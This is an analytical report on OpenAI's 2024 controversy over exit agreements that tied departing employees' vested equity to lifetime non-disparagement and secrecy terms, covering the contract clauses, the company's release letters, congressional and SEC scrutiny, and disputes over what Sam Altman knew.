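# OpenAI's response to the 2024 dispute over its non-disparagement agreements and vested equity

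## What did OpenAI's exit papers require, and how did they become public?

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, an article for the news site Vox, that OpenAI made departing employees promise never to criticise it. Those who refused stood to lose equity they had already earned, which in many cases was probably worth millions of dollars. A day later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known of the provision. By 22 May, according to a follow-up story in Vox, OpenAI had promised never to take away vested equity and was releasing former staff from the promise not to criticise it, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Piper was concerned that the people who knew most about OpenAI's conduct could not speak, even though the company had told the public that its technology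 could be very dangerous and that it welcomed outside scrutiny.

### Vesting and OpenAI's profit units

Equity is a stake in a company's ownership or profits. Employees earn it gradually by staying in the job, a process called vesting. Vox reported that equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay at OpenAI, which was worth about $80 billion at the time. Staff held their equity through two companies, Aestas, LLC and Aestas Management Company, LLC. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023) has a standard four-year vesting schedule. A quarter of the grant vests on its first anniversary, and the rest vests in equal monthly steps over the next three years. Someone who left after two and a half years would therefore have 62.5 percent of the grant vested and would lose the rest.

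Departing employees ordinarily lose their unvested equity. The dispute was over vested equity, which tech workers tend to regard as pay they have already earned.

OpenAI employees vested Profit Participation Units (PPUs), which are claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. The cover of the Aestas agreement carries a warning that the company may never make a profit and has no obligation to. Until there are profits, a unit is worth whatever a buyer will pay for it. Unlike Google shares, the units did not trade on a stock exchange, and under section 7.2(a) holders could not transfer any part of their interest without the company's consent. In practice, they waited for tender offers, which are sales that the company organises or approves, so an employee could leave with a fortune on paper and wait years to turn any of it into cash.

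### The clawback clause

Under section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement, dated 10 April 2023 and signed by Altman, departing members could lose their vested units. They had 60 days to sign and return a "general release of claims". If they didn't, their units were reduced to zero as of the day they left, and they had to return any payouts received since then.

Section 7.5(c) required a departing employee to release claims against Aestas, LLC and its other members over matters up to the date of departure. This fits the ordinary legal meaning of a general release, which is a promise not to sue. The section does not mention criticism or secrecy.

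However, the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which gave the company control over the drafting. The agreement set three limits on what the company could demand. It could not use the release to remove a leaver's right to indemnification (protection against certain legal losses), to payouts that it had failed to make through gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or to redress for anything done after the departure. None of these limits mentions speech. A new recruit who read the agreement closely would have expected to waive some lawsuits on leaving, but the lifelong non-disparagement requirement appeared only in the release itself.

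### The separation letter and the General Release

Departing employees received two documents. The first was a separation letter, in which OpenAI (2024) confirmed the resignation and declared the employee a "Withdrawn Member" of the Aestas companies as of their last day of work. OpenAI warned that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". It cited section 4 of the individual grant agreements for this rule rather than section 7.5(c), which set the same deadline.

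The second paper was the General Release, a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs. Its waiver of lawsuits alone went well past what section 7.5(c) describes. Under paragraph 6, departing employees gave up claims against OpenAI and its officers, investors and affiliates, including claims over discrimination, unpaid wages and retaliation, and claims they did not yet know about. The only exceptions were claims that the law does not allow people to waive.

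Departing employees got very little in return. A contract normally needs consideration, meaning something of value that each side gives for the other's promise, and an employer who wants a departing employee's signature usually offers severance pay. OpenAI offered none in this document. Under paragraph 1 the employee would "retain all equity Units, if any, vested as of the Termination Date", and under paragraph 2 that was the whole payment. OpenAI was therefore offering equity that the employee had good reason to think was already earned in exchange for silence.

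A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the silence terms were unenforceable because contract law generally does not let one side impose new terms on the other without promising something new in exchange. The commenter had neither seen the contracts nor researched California law. OpenAI could argue that the units had always been conditional on a release, so being allowed to keep them was worth something. The strength of that argument depends on how broadly the words "acceptable to the Company" can be read.

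In paragraph 10, the leaver agreed to keep the contract's terms confidential "now and forever". The leaver could share them with a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant, a spouse or partner, parents and children, but not with siblings, and was liable if any of these people disclosed them. Piper reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a violation. The paragraph explicitly covers only the contract's terms, not its existence, but admitting to a duty of silence would itself disclose a term. At least one signatory understood it that way. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a former employee recalls feeling unable to mention the non-disparagement agreement even after OpenAI had lifted it, and writing to HR for permission, which it gave.

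The non-disparagement clause was in paragraph 14. Departing employees promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause protected OpenAI and its officers, employees, investors and lawyers. It had no exception for true statements. It also had no end date, which is why Piper described it as lasting for the rest of a person's life. It probably covered a public warning that OpenAI was neglecting safety, though it might not have covered a mild technical disagreement.

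Former employees who signed could still lose their units. Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI could establish a breach, it could recover what they had received under the contract, explicitly including equity, along with damages and legal fees.

Under paragraph 24, the General Release became void unless the departing employee signed it within seven days, although the clawback clause allowed 60 days. Vox reviewed two cases in which the papers expired after a week. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When the other asked for two more weeks, the company answered that not signing "could impact your equity".

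The contract allowed some disclosures. Under paragraph 5, departing employees could still file charges with state and federal agencies, give them information and take part in their investigations, but could not collect any money as a result. Paragraphs 10 and 14 made an exception for "protected concerted activity", the legal term for employees acting together over pay and working conditions, to the extent that the law forbids employees to sign that right away. Departing employees could also obey court orders, and paragraph 10 let them disclose sexual harassment or abuse unless they were the accused. None of these exceptions covered telling a newspaper that the company was careless about AI risk.

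An invented example shows how the terms worked together. Suppose a leaver has $2 million of vested units.

- If she signs within the week, she keeps the units and gets nothing more. She has no cash until a tender offer comes along, and she has given up her legal claims and her freedom to criticise.
- If she refuses, her units go to zero once the 60 days are up. She can criticise OpenAI as she likes, but she still cannot reveal its confidential information, because the secrecy agreement she signed on joining remains in force.
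- If she signs and three years later tells a reporter that OpenAI cuts corners on safety, OpenAI can bring a claim against her. If it wins, it can take back the $2 million of units and charge her for damages and its lawyers.

These are the powers OpenAI had on paper. The company told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

### How the papers came out

According to *OpenAI Exodus*, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI on or before 18 April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence in the company to behave responsibly around the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. He did not sign the General Release.

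Kokotajlo disclosed how much hegave up by refusing in a thread on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, after a user named simeon_c suggested that funders compensate him. He replied that he had taken on no new obligations when he left, and that the equity he gave up "probably would have been about 85% of my family's net worth at least". When another user asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that his family had given up $85 of every $100 it would have had. He explained that he had wanted to remain able to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he wanted to say. One reader assumed that he meant unvested equity, since companies do not usually tie vested equity to an exit agreement, but later added a correction calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal".

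In mid-May, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike resigned. They had led the company's superalignment team, which worked on keeping future superhuman AI safe. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and outsiders began to guess at what nobody inside the company would tell them. Piper had by then seen the exit agreement, and on 17 May she reported that it explained much of the silence. OpenAI responded only after publication, telling her that it would not cancel people's vested equity if they declined to sign. Sources close to the company told her this was a change of policy. When she asked the spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

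Readers could soon check her description against the documents. On 22 May Vox published key documents from the hundreds of pages it had obtained, and the next day it added three versions of the exit papers.

### Would the terms have held up?

Vox consulted four experts in employment and labour law. One of them, the California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual", though that doesn't settle whether a lawsuit would have succeeded. The closest legal authority is *McLaren Macomb*, a February 2023 decision of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces US labour law. A hospital had offered furloughed workers severance agreements that, like OpenAI's, barred them from disparaging the employer or disclosing the terms. The board held that employers may not offer employees agreements that broadly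 waive their labour rights, according to its announcement, *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements*. The ruling applies with or without a union, but *Drafter Beware*, by the law firm Proskauer, notes that it excludes managers and supervisors, so OpenAI's more senior leavers could not have relied on it. The rights it protects concern working conditions, so they might not cover a warning about the dangers of AI. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 without deciding whether the board's new standard was correct, according to the law firm Fredrikson. The NLRB (2026) still applied that standard in April 2026, with two members open to reconsidering it. By August its general counsel had asked the board to overrule it, as Foley's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* reports. Neither of the two Vox stories cites a court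 ruling on OpenAI's own papers. Such a ruling was unlikely because paragraph 20(a) of the General Release sent disputes, apart from requests for injunctions, to private arbitration in San Francisco.

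## What did OpenAI promise, and whom did its letters release?

OpenAI made concessions in steps. On 18 May 2024, its chief executive posted a promise about equity. A promise about speech followed on 22 May, and letters to individual former employees on 23 May. That summer, under questioning from Congress, the company described what it had done in stronger words than some of the letters contained.

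### From Altman's post to the letters

Altman posted on X on Saturday 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He denied having known about the clawback clause and wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign a separation or non-disparagement agreement. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he added. He promised less to former employees who had already signed, writing that anyone worried about an old agreement could contact him, and "we'll fix that too".

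Read narrowly, this promise protected people who refused to sign, but most former employees had probably signed. Those who had signed risked losing their units later, under paragraph 11 of the General Release, if they criticised the company. Altman's "full stop" might cover that case, but his specific assurance did not. The offer to fix old agreements also put the burden on former employees, who had to tell the chief executive that they wanted to be free to criticise his company while it could still enforce the contract against them.

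Altman and other executives answered questions about the exit contract at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). OpenAI also told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement" to release them from the non-disparagement clause. Some readers worried that the word "standard" might exclude anyone who had negotiated changes to the papers. In a fuller statement, which Quartz quoted, OpenAI promised never to take away vested equity, even from people who had not signed, and to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also dropped the word "standard" when describing whom it would release, saying it would free former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

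This went well beyond Altman's post. People who had signed no longer had to ask to be released, and employees who left in the future would not be subject to the non-disparagement clause.

OpenAI sent the release letters on Thursday 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes one, in which OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed the General Release. The company also notified current staff. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, apologised for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us".

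Bloomberg reported that OpenAI confirmed it was releasing "a majority" of past employees. That could mean anything from just over half to nearly all of them, so OpenAI may have made only a narrow exception for mutual agreements, or it may have left out many people.

### How binding were the letters?

Former employees compared their emails in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, and the wording varied. One commenter quoted a version in which OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", meaning the whole exit contract. Another had an email that released them only from "any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision within any such agreement". (A non-solicitation provision is a promise not to recruit the company's staff.) Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, said OpenAI told her it would release her from those two provisions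 in the General Release, and that it "does not intend to enforce" them in other documents she had signed.

These phrases have different legal effects. If OpenAI releases someone from a duty, the duty ends, and the company cannot revive it on its own. If it waives the duty, the duty stays in the contract but the company gives up its right to enforce it. Courts sometimes let a party withdraw a waiver for the future if it gives fair notice and the other side has not already relied on the waiver. A statement of intention is weaker still, because it only describes the company's present plans. OpenAI could have truthfully said in May 2024 that it did not intend to sue anyone, and then decided to sue in 2027.

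By that measure, "releasing you from" was the best wording to receive, but it covered less. It released the former employee from only two named provisions, so the secrecy terms in paragraph 10 remained in force. A promise not to enforce any of the agreement would cover those terms and, read literally, even the former employee's waiver of lawsuits.

The former employee who wrote to HR for permission to speak about the release was in this position. They had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was purely a nonprofit, and had no equity for the company to threaten. After seeing the broader wording, they concluded that the problem might not apply to people who had worked there after 2019. Barnes's case suggests that it sometimes did, because she had held OpenAI equity and still got the narrower release.

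Barnes also recalled that the General Release could be modified only in writing signed by both parties, and she had only an informal email from one of them. In *OpenAI: Fallout*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) doubted that the letters were binding. He argued that former employees had given nothing in return for being released, that the two sides had signed no new agreement, and that it was unclear whether the sender had the authority to bind the company.

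The objection about authority is fair, but the others look weaker. A rule requiring two signatures stops either side from imposing new terms on the other, but OpenAI was giving up its own rights, which a party can usually do without amending the contract. If California law governs, section 1541 of the state's Civil Code also helps former employees, because it allows a written release to end an obligation even when the person granting it gets nothing new in return. So an email with the words "releasing you from" probably bound OpenAI, if the sender had authority.

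"Does not intend to enforce" offers weaker protection. A former employee who criticised OpenAI after receiving that wording could invoke estoppel, a rule that can stop a party from going back on an assurance once someone has reasonably relied on it. This is a decent argument, but they would have to make it while defending a claim from a far richer opponent. A short amendment signed by both sides would have avoided the issue.

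The promise about equity was firmer because "will not cancel" is a commitment about the future, and OpenAI made it to both signers and non-signers. But it covered only cancellation, not the damages and legal fees that OpenAI could claim under paragraph 11, or access to tender offers.

The letters also did not free anyone from the separate confidentiality agreements that staff sign on joining. Barnes thought these mattered more than the non-disparagement clause, because criticism based on what a person saw inside the company would already break them. The clause only made a difference to criticism based on public information. She also said that AI companies have informal power over critics, since they can become less willing to collaborate with them or make life harder for their friends on the staff. Barnes could not recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She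 was influenced instead by wanting to be known for keeping to what she had signed. This is one person's experience, and she had sold all her equity the year before, but it suggests that even a release with no loopholes would have freed people to say less than outsiders hoped.

### Who received a release?

The LessWrong user aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on 30 May, a week after the letters went out. Using an incomplete list of former staff, aysja and collaborators estimated that over 500 people might have signed exit agreements with the clause. They first found three who had publicly reported being released, and later five, about one percent of that estimate. They suspected OpenAI had not written to everyone.

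They worried most about former employees who now worked on AI policy or safety testing. Their examples included Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. Someone who judges OpenAI's models on the public's behalf should not be bound by a lifelong promise not to harm the company's reputation. Because of the secrecy terms, the public could not find out who was bound by one.

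The post's title refers to warrant canaries. Some companies publish a notice that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and take it down if one arrives. Similarly, former employees who were free of the clause would say so publicly. As more of them did, the silence of the others would more strongly suggest that they were still bound by it.

The post estimates that 500 people may have signed and counts five who announced their release, but neither number measures how many people OpenAI released. The estimate probably includes people who never signed. Three of the people the post originally singled out (Chris Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot) reported that they had not signed, and aysja removed their names. The count of five leaves out anyone who was released but did not announce it.

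Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted". She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get an email, but in every case she knew of, they could get released by writing to OpenAI's HR department.

When aysja asked for her reasons, Piper said that she had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the letters went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed the same. No one had told her they were left out, and she thought it reasonably likely that such a person would have contacted her anonymously. She also doubted that OpenAI would promise to release people and then quietly fail to do it, since this would be unpopular, hard to hide and of little use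 to the company.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who had received a release, explained why so few others had announced theirs. He said that some legal ambiguity remained and that the company had other ways to retaliate. Some people were still working out what to say. Most did not want to attach their names to a controversy, and most had no wish to disparage OpenAI anyway, so the release did not seem like a big deal to them. He thought some might not have noticed the clause when they signed.

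Aysja accepted this for ordinary staff but was still surprised that people in policy and testing roles had stayed silent, because an active non-disparagement clause ought to disqualify someone from most such jobs. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released them too, if they had ever signed one. Neither side had much evidence about that group.

On the broader question, Piper's evidence is better than aysja's because she had asked people directly, while aysja was inferring from silence that Hilton could explain in several ordinary ways. Piper's sources were not a random sample, but former employees who talk to reporters are unlikely to be the people OpenAI would most want to release, if it knew who they were. The clearest gap in her account concerns the earliest employees to leave. Someone who had signed in 2018, missed the news and never wrote to HR might not have known that a release was available.

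### The mutual exception

OpenAI never promised to release people whose non-disparagement agreements were mutual. In the standard General Release, only the departing employee promised not to disparage the other party. In a mutual agreement, OpenAI made that promise too. There is an ordinary reason to treat the two differently. If OpenAI released only the former employee, it would still be barred from disparaging someone who was free to disparage it. If it cancelled both promises, the former employee would lose a protection they had perhaps bargained for.

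OpenAI named nobody in its statement. Since the standard papers contained no such promise by the company, a leaver would presumably have had to negotiate for one, which suggests senior people with lawyers and some leverage. Piper wrote that the exception included Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and "likely also Anthropic leadership", meaning the leaders of a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Hilton's "strong guess" was that the exception covered only the original departures to Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior people.

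Another commenter took this to mean that Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, who all left OpenAI for Anthropic, were probably still under the clause. The commenter was guessing from a claim about Anthropic that Piper herself had hedged, and nobody in the discussion produced an agreement. Piper stated Sutskever's case as fact but didn't give her source.

If the guesses are right, the exception covered few people, but they included some of those best placed to criticise OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic's founders had left to build a competitor and would have known a good deal about how OpenAI made decisions in its earlier years.

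### Assurances to Congress and the complaint to the SEC

On 22 July five senators led by Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees. They also asked about terms that could keep critics out of tender offers (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

Kwon answered on 31 July. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, he pledged that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements except where they were mutual. Two other members of Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, described his answer in stronger terms in a letter to Altman the following week. According to Warren and Trahan (2024), Kwon wrote that the company had voided the provisions for all current and former employees and told them so in May, then sent a follow-up message and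 updated the relevant documents in July.

On 1 August Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had "voided" the non-disparagement terms and the provisions that gave it the right to cancel vested equity. A spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told reporters that the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees back in May", according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

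"Voided" goes further than "does not intend to enforce", because a void term cannot be enforced whatever the company intends. An email stating an intention probably had not voided anything in May. The August statements may still have helped the people who received the emails, because OpenAI would have struggled to persuade an arbitrator that the terms still applied after its chief executive had publicly declared them void. Bourgeois's "all" is hard to reconcile with the exception for mutual agreements that Kwon had kept in his letter the day before.

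Members of Congress asked OpenAI for the documents. On 19 and 29 July, Senator Chuck Grassley's staff requested records. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether the company had removed the restrictive language from its agreements and requested copies of the new versions by 15 August. His spokesperson said OpenAI had not yet supplied the agreements his staff had asked for. Warren and Trahan requested the May and July messages as well, by 22 August. The employee handbook now told staff that they could report concerns to any government agency, and Warren and Trahan also asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employee's signed contract.

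Grassley's office had by then shared with reporters a letter about a whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. The letter, dated 1 July, represented "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's NDAs*. Their law firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

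- non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
- a requirement to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- secrecy about agreements that themselves contained violations
- a waiver of the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

Paragraph 5 of the General Release protected reports to federal agencies, which weakens the first two charges as they apply to that document. But it also barred signers from collecting money for such reports, which is close to what the fourth charge describes. The complaint also covered other agreements that OpenAI's staff had signed, so the first two charges may rest on those.

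The whistleblowers wanted the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper one, and make it notify all past and current employees of the violations and of their right to report. That notice would have reached the people who left early on and who, according to Piper, had to ask for their release.

OpenAI's reforms in May 2024 would not have ruled out a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement even though KBR had agreed to correct the wording and contact employees who had signed it. The agency settled a similar case against the retailer Foot Locker on 22 May 2026, over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking the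 same rule as in the Foot Locker case, Rule 21F-17(a). It forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC, so it does not protect a former employee who wants to tell a newspaper that OpenAI is careless about safety.

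## Did Altman and other executives know about the clawback clause?

Altman apologised over the clawback clause on 18 May 2024, saying he had not known what was happening. Four days later Vox published an agreement that contained the clause and bore his signature, and many readers concluded that he had lied. He may have lied, but he could also have signed the clause without reading it, or read it without knowing that his staff were using it to keep departing employees silent. The evidence is much stronger on some of these points than on others.

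### What Altman and Kwon claimed

Altman wrote that there had been "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs". He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He also said the team had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month, according to Zee News' *OpenAI Never Clawed Back Any Employee's Vested Equity*.

It is unclear what "this" refers to. Piper took Altman to mean that he hadn't known OpenAI had provisions threatening equity at all. But he may have been denying only that he knew staff were threatening departing employees, since he said the provision was in the exit papers, and "happening" is an odd word for a clause in a contract. He could then have read the clause in the Aestas agreement and still been telling the truth, though his apology would have misled most of the people who read it.

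Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave his account in a staff message leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision had been in place since 2019. "The team did catch this ~month ago," he wrote, and he said the delay was "on me". Piper treated this as the same claim of ignorance that Altman had made, but in the lines she quoted, Kwon takes the blame for the delay and does not say that he had been unaware of the provision.

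OpenAI spokesperson Tanya Takahashi told IT Brew (2024) that Altman's post was the extent of the company's statement. In a fuller statement on 22 May, OpenAI apologised for "only changing this language now" but did not say who had known about the clause.

### Who signed what

Three senior executives had their names on the papers that Vox published.

| Executive | Document | Threat to vested units | Silence terms |
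|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Aestas agreement, April 2023 | Cancelled unless the leaver signs a release within 60 days | None |
| Jason Kwon, signing as general counsel | Separation letter, 2024 | Leaver must sign within 60 days to keep them | None |
| Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | General Release, 2024 | Keeping them is the only payment for signing | Secrecy and non-disparagement |

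Altman's name is in all three signature blocks of the Aestas, LLC agreement. He signed for both sides, once for OpenAI GP, which managed Aestas, and twice for the members, who held the interests in Aestas and stood to lose their units. OpenAI GP had authority to sign for the members as their attorney-in-fact, which is a convenient way to amend a contract with many parties.

It would be harder for Kwon to claim he didn't know about the clause. The separation letter is just over a page long, and its warning about vested units is in plain English. He signed it as general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, below the signature of Diane Yoon, the vice president in charge of personnel. The general counsel is the person most likely to have approved the form letter, though he may not have reread each copy he signed.

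The General Release is the only one of the three documents that states both what departing employees promised and what they received in return. It has Lightcap's signature block, and Vox reported that he signed it. Anyone who read it knew that departing employees were promising silence in return for nothing except units they had already vested. Piper's second article contains no explanation from Lightcap. The documents therefore count most against him and Kwon, although Altman made the public denial.

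### Had Altman read the clause?

It is easy to believe that Altman could have signed one agreement without knowing about its clawback clause. The clause is on page 51 of a dense document, among rules about taxes, transfers and capital accounts. Its heading is "Release of Claims", so someone skimming the page would probably expect a routine waiver of lawsuits. The 2023 agreement was also "amended and restated", meaning it replaced an earlier version, and by Kwon's account the provision went back to 2019. Lawyers who brief a busy chief executive on a new version tend to tell him what has changed, so they might not have mentioned a four-year-old clause.

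Altman's critics reply that the consequence under that heading was not routine. Zvi Mowshowitz argued that lawyers do not add a term like this to a company's documents without consulting anyone. The same page of the agreement gave OpenAI another power to cancel units. Section 7.5(d) let the company reduce the units of certain removed members to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". It applied, for instance, to members removed because the company had decided in good faith that keeping them would be materially adverse to its interests. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, so its chief executive had good reason to understand how they could lose it.

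Mowshowitz also heard from someone who drafts such employment agreements and who, before reading Piper's article, wanted to defend most of OpenAI's actions as standard practice. That helps Altman a little, since a clause is easier to overlook if specialists find it unremarkable. But even this person would not defend treating a "release of claims" as a promise never to criticise the company, and thought a seven-day deadline for signing was highly unusual.

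Mowshowitz's argument makes it likely that somebody senior decided on the clause, though not necessarily Altman. It would help to know who signed the versions before 2023, because if Altman signed those too and still didn't know about the clause, he must have missed it more than once. If he read it even once, he knew that OpenAI could cancel vested equity, and most readers understood him to be denying that he knew this.

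### Did he know that OpenAI was using it to obtain silence?

Altman could not have learned about the non-disparagement clause from page 51, because the clause appeared only in the General Release. His signature got most of the attention in May 2024, but it is weak evidence for the more serious charge that he knew OpenAI was using people's earned pay to stop them from criticising it.

Piper's article contains no direct evidence that Altman knew, such as a message briefing him on the exit terms or a draft of the General Release with his comments. But it shows that people below him treated the threat as routine. The representative who warned a leaver in spring 2024 that not signing could affect their equity added, "That's true for everyone, and we're just doing things by the book." With another leaver, who had sought legal advice, the company stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead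 threatened to bar him from selling them. Somebody had evidently thought about which threat would hold up, but Piper could not establish who had authorised it.

A better argument against Altman starts from the number of people who signed. Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI in 2023, wrote in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The standard exit papers offered nothing else in return for signing. So if Altman knew that departing employees were promising never to disparage OpenAI, he can hardly have thought that they were all doing it for nothing.

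Altman may have believed that departing employees were signing ordinary waivers, or he may never have asked. The secrecy terms kept former staff from discussing the matter openly, and complaints would have gone to HR or the lawyers first. But if he was unaware from 2019 to 2024, nobody in either department raised it with him in all that time, although the company's staff cared a great deal about their equity and their freedom to speak about AI risk. That is possible, but only if HR and the lawyers were remarkably discreet or Altman was remarkably incurious.

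Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who left in 2024, said that OpenAI fired him just before his first equity was due to vest. OpenAI then offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit documents, and he refused, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI #8*. This is weak evidence about the clawback clause, because OpenAI was free to offer him equity that hadn't vested, and employers often pay for a release in that way. But it does suggest that managers saw equity as something to exchange for signatures, and that the practice was more than a leftover form.

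In a statement of 4 June, Kokotajlo wrote that both the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI had made it clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days. He told the company that he could not sign because he did not think the policy was ethical, and it accepted his decision. Someone at OpenAI had therefore heard the ethical objection from a departing researcher weeks before the press did. Kokotajlo was troubled that the leaders who had approved the policy now denied knowing about it. He did not write that he had discussed the policy with Altman, so his evidence on whether Altman knew is the same documents everyone else had seen.

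### When did OpenAI notice?

Kwon's "~month ago" points to about the third week of April. Kokotajlo left around then, and his refusal may have alerted the team, though this is a guess from the dates.

Mowshowitz gives a different chronology, in which OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating its documents in April. The two accounts are consistent only if Kwon was giving the date when OpenAI began fixing the documents, not when it noticed the problem.

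Mowshowitz also reports that Piper had papers with the old language, signed by Lightcap and dated as late as 29 April. The published separation letter and General Release have the day and month removed, so readers can't check the date against them. If the date is right, OpenAI kept sending the threat after noticing it. On Kwon's account, this went on for about a week, which could be ordinary corporate slowness. If OpenAI noticed in February, it went on for at least two months.

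Even the shorter overlap mattered to the people leaving. Someone who received the General Release on 29 April would have had until 6 May to sign it, 11 days before OpenAI first made a public promise about vested equity on 17 May. The company could have sent that person a short email saying to ignore the threat to their equity, without waiting to rewrite the contract.

Altman's post also did not say when he had found out about the clause, though by 18 May he knew that staff had been fixing the papers for about a month. His statement that he "did not know" could be true of the previous five years even if he did know during several weeks when departing employees were under pressure to sign.

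### What OpenAI left unanswered

Piper asked OpenAI whether and how the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly but sent her Kwon's apology for the distress it had caused. It did not respond when she asked whether Altman's denial conflicted with his signature.

Business Insider wrote that Piper's story called Altman's denial into question, which is fair. Gizmodo went further and wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know". According to The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Claims Ignorance on Equity Clawbacks But Data Says Otherwise*, X users attached a note to Altman's post stating that senior leaders, including him, "were very much aware" of the clawback provisions. That wording is reasonable for Lightcap and probably for Kwon, but in Altman's case it treats a signature as proof of awareness.

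### Markov's declaration and the Musk trial

The most serious accusation came in April 2025 from Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. In an attached declaration, Markov wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement" in making departing employees sign lifetime non-disparagement agreements (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

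Markov's declaration is most useful as evidence of what Altman denied. According to Futurism's account of the declaration, Altman told an all-hands meeting, probably the one on 22 May, that he did not know the clause existed, and Vox published the documents immediately afterwards. If this paraphrase is accurate, the narrow reading of Altman's post is wrong, because he denied knowing about the clause itself, not just how his staff were using it.

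Markov adds less on whether the denial was false. In the passage quoted by The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*, he introduces the charge of lying with "This course of events led me to believe". He inferred this from the denial and the signature, as outsiders had done a year earlier, and the press accounts of his declaration mention no private conversation or internal message. Altman's signature was on the agreement with the clawback clause, not on the non-disparagement agreements themselves.

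Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether Markov was right. She refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to resolve.

Altman testified in the same case in May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman said he believed so, according to the Daily Journal. Molo also suggested that Altman had misled the Senate about his financial stake in OpenAI. The judge stopped Molo when he tried to raise a recent New Yorker profile that was largely about Altman's honesty, Tech Brew reported. None of these questions required Altman to explain what he had known about the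 exit papers. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the nonprofit, so its verdict is not a finding that Altman told the truth in May 2024.

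## Could former employees still be kept from selling their equity?

In May 2024 OpenAI promised never to cancel vested equity, but it did not promise to let former employees sell it. For someone holding units in a private company, being able to sell them matters nearly as much as keeping them. Section 7.1 of the Aestas, LLC agreement voided any sale made without the company's consent. That left tender offers, which OpenAI controlled, so a former employee excluded from them could not turn units into cash.

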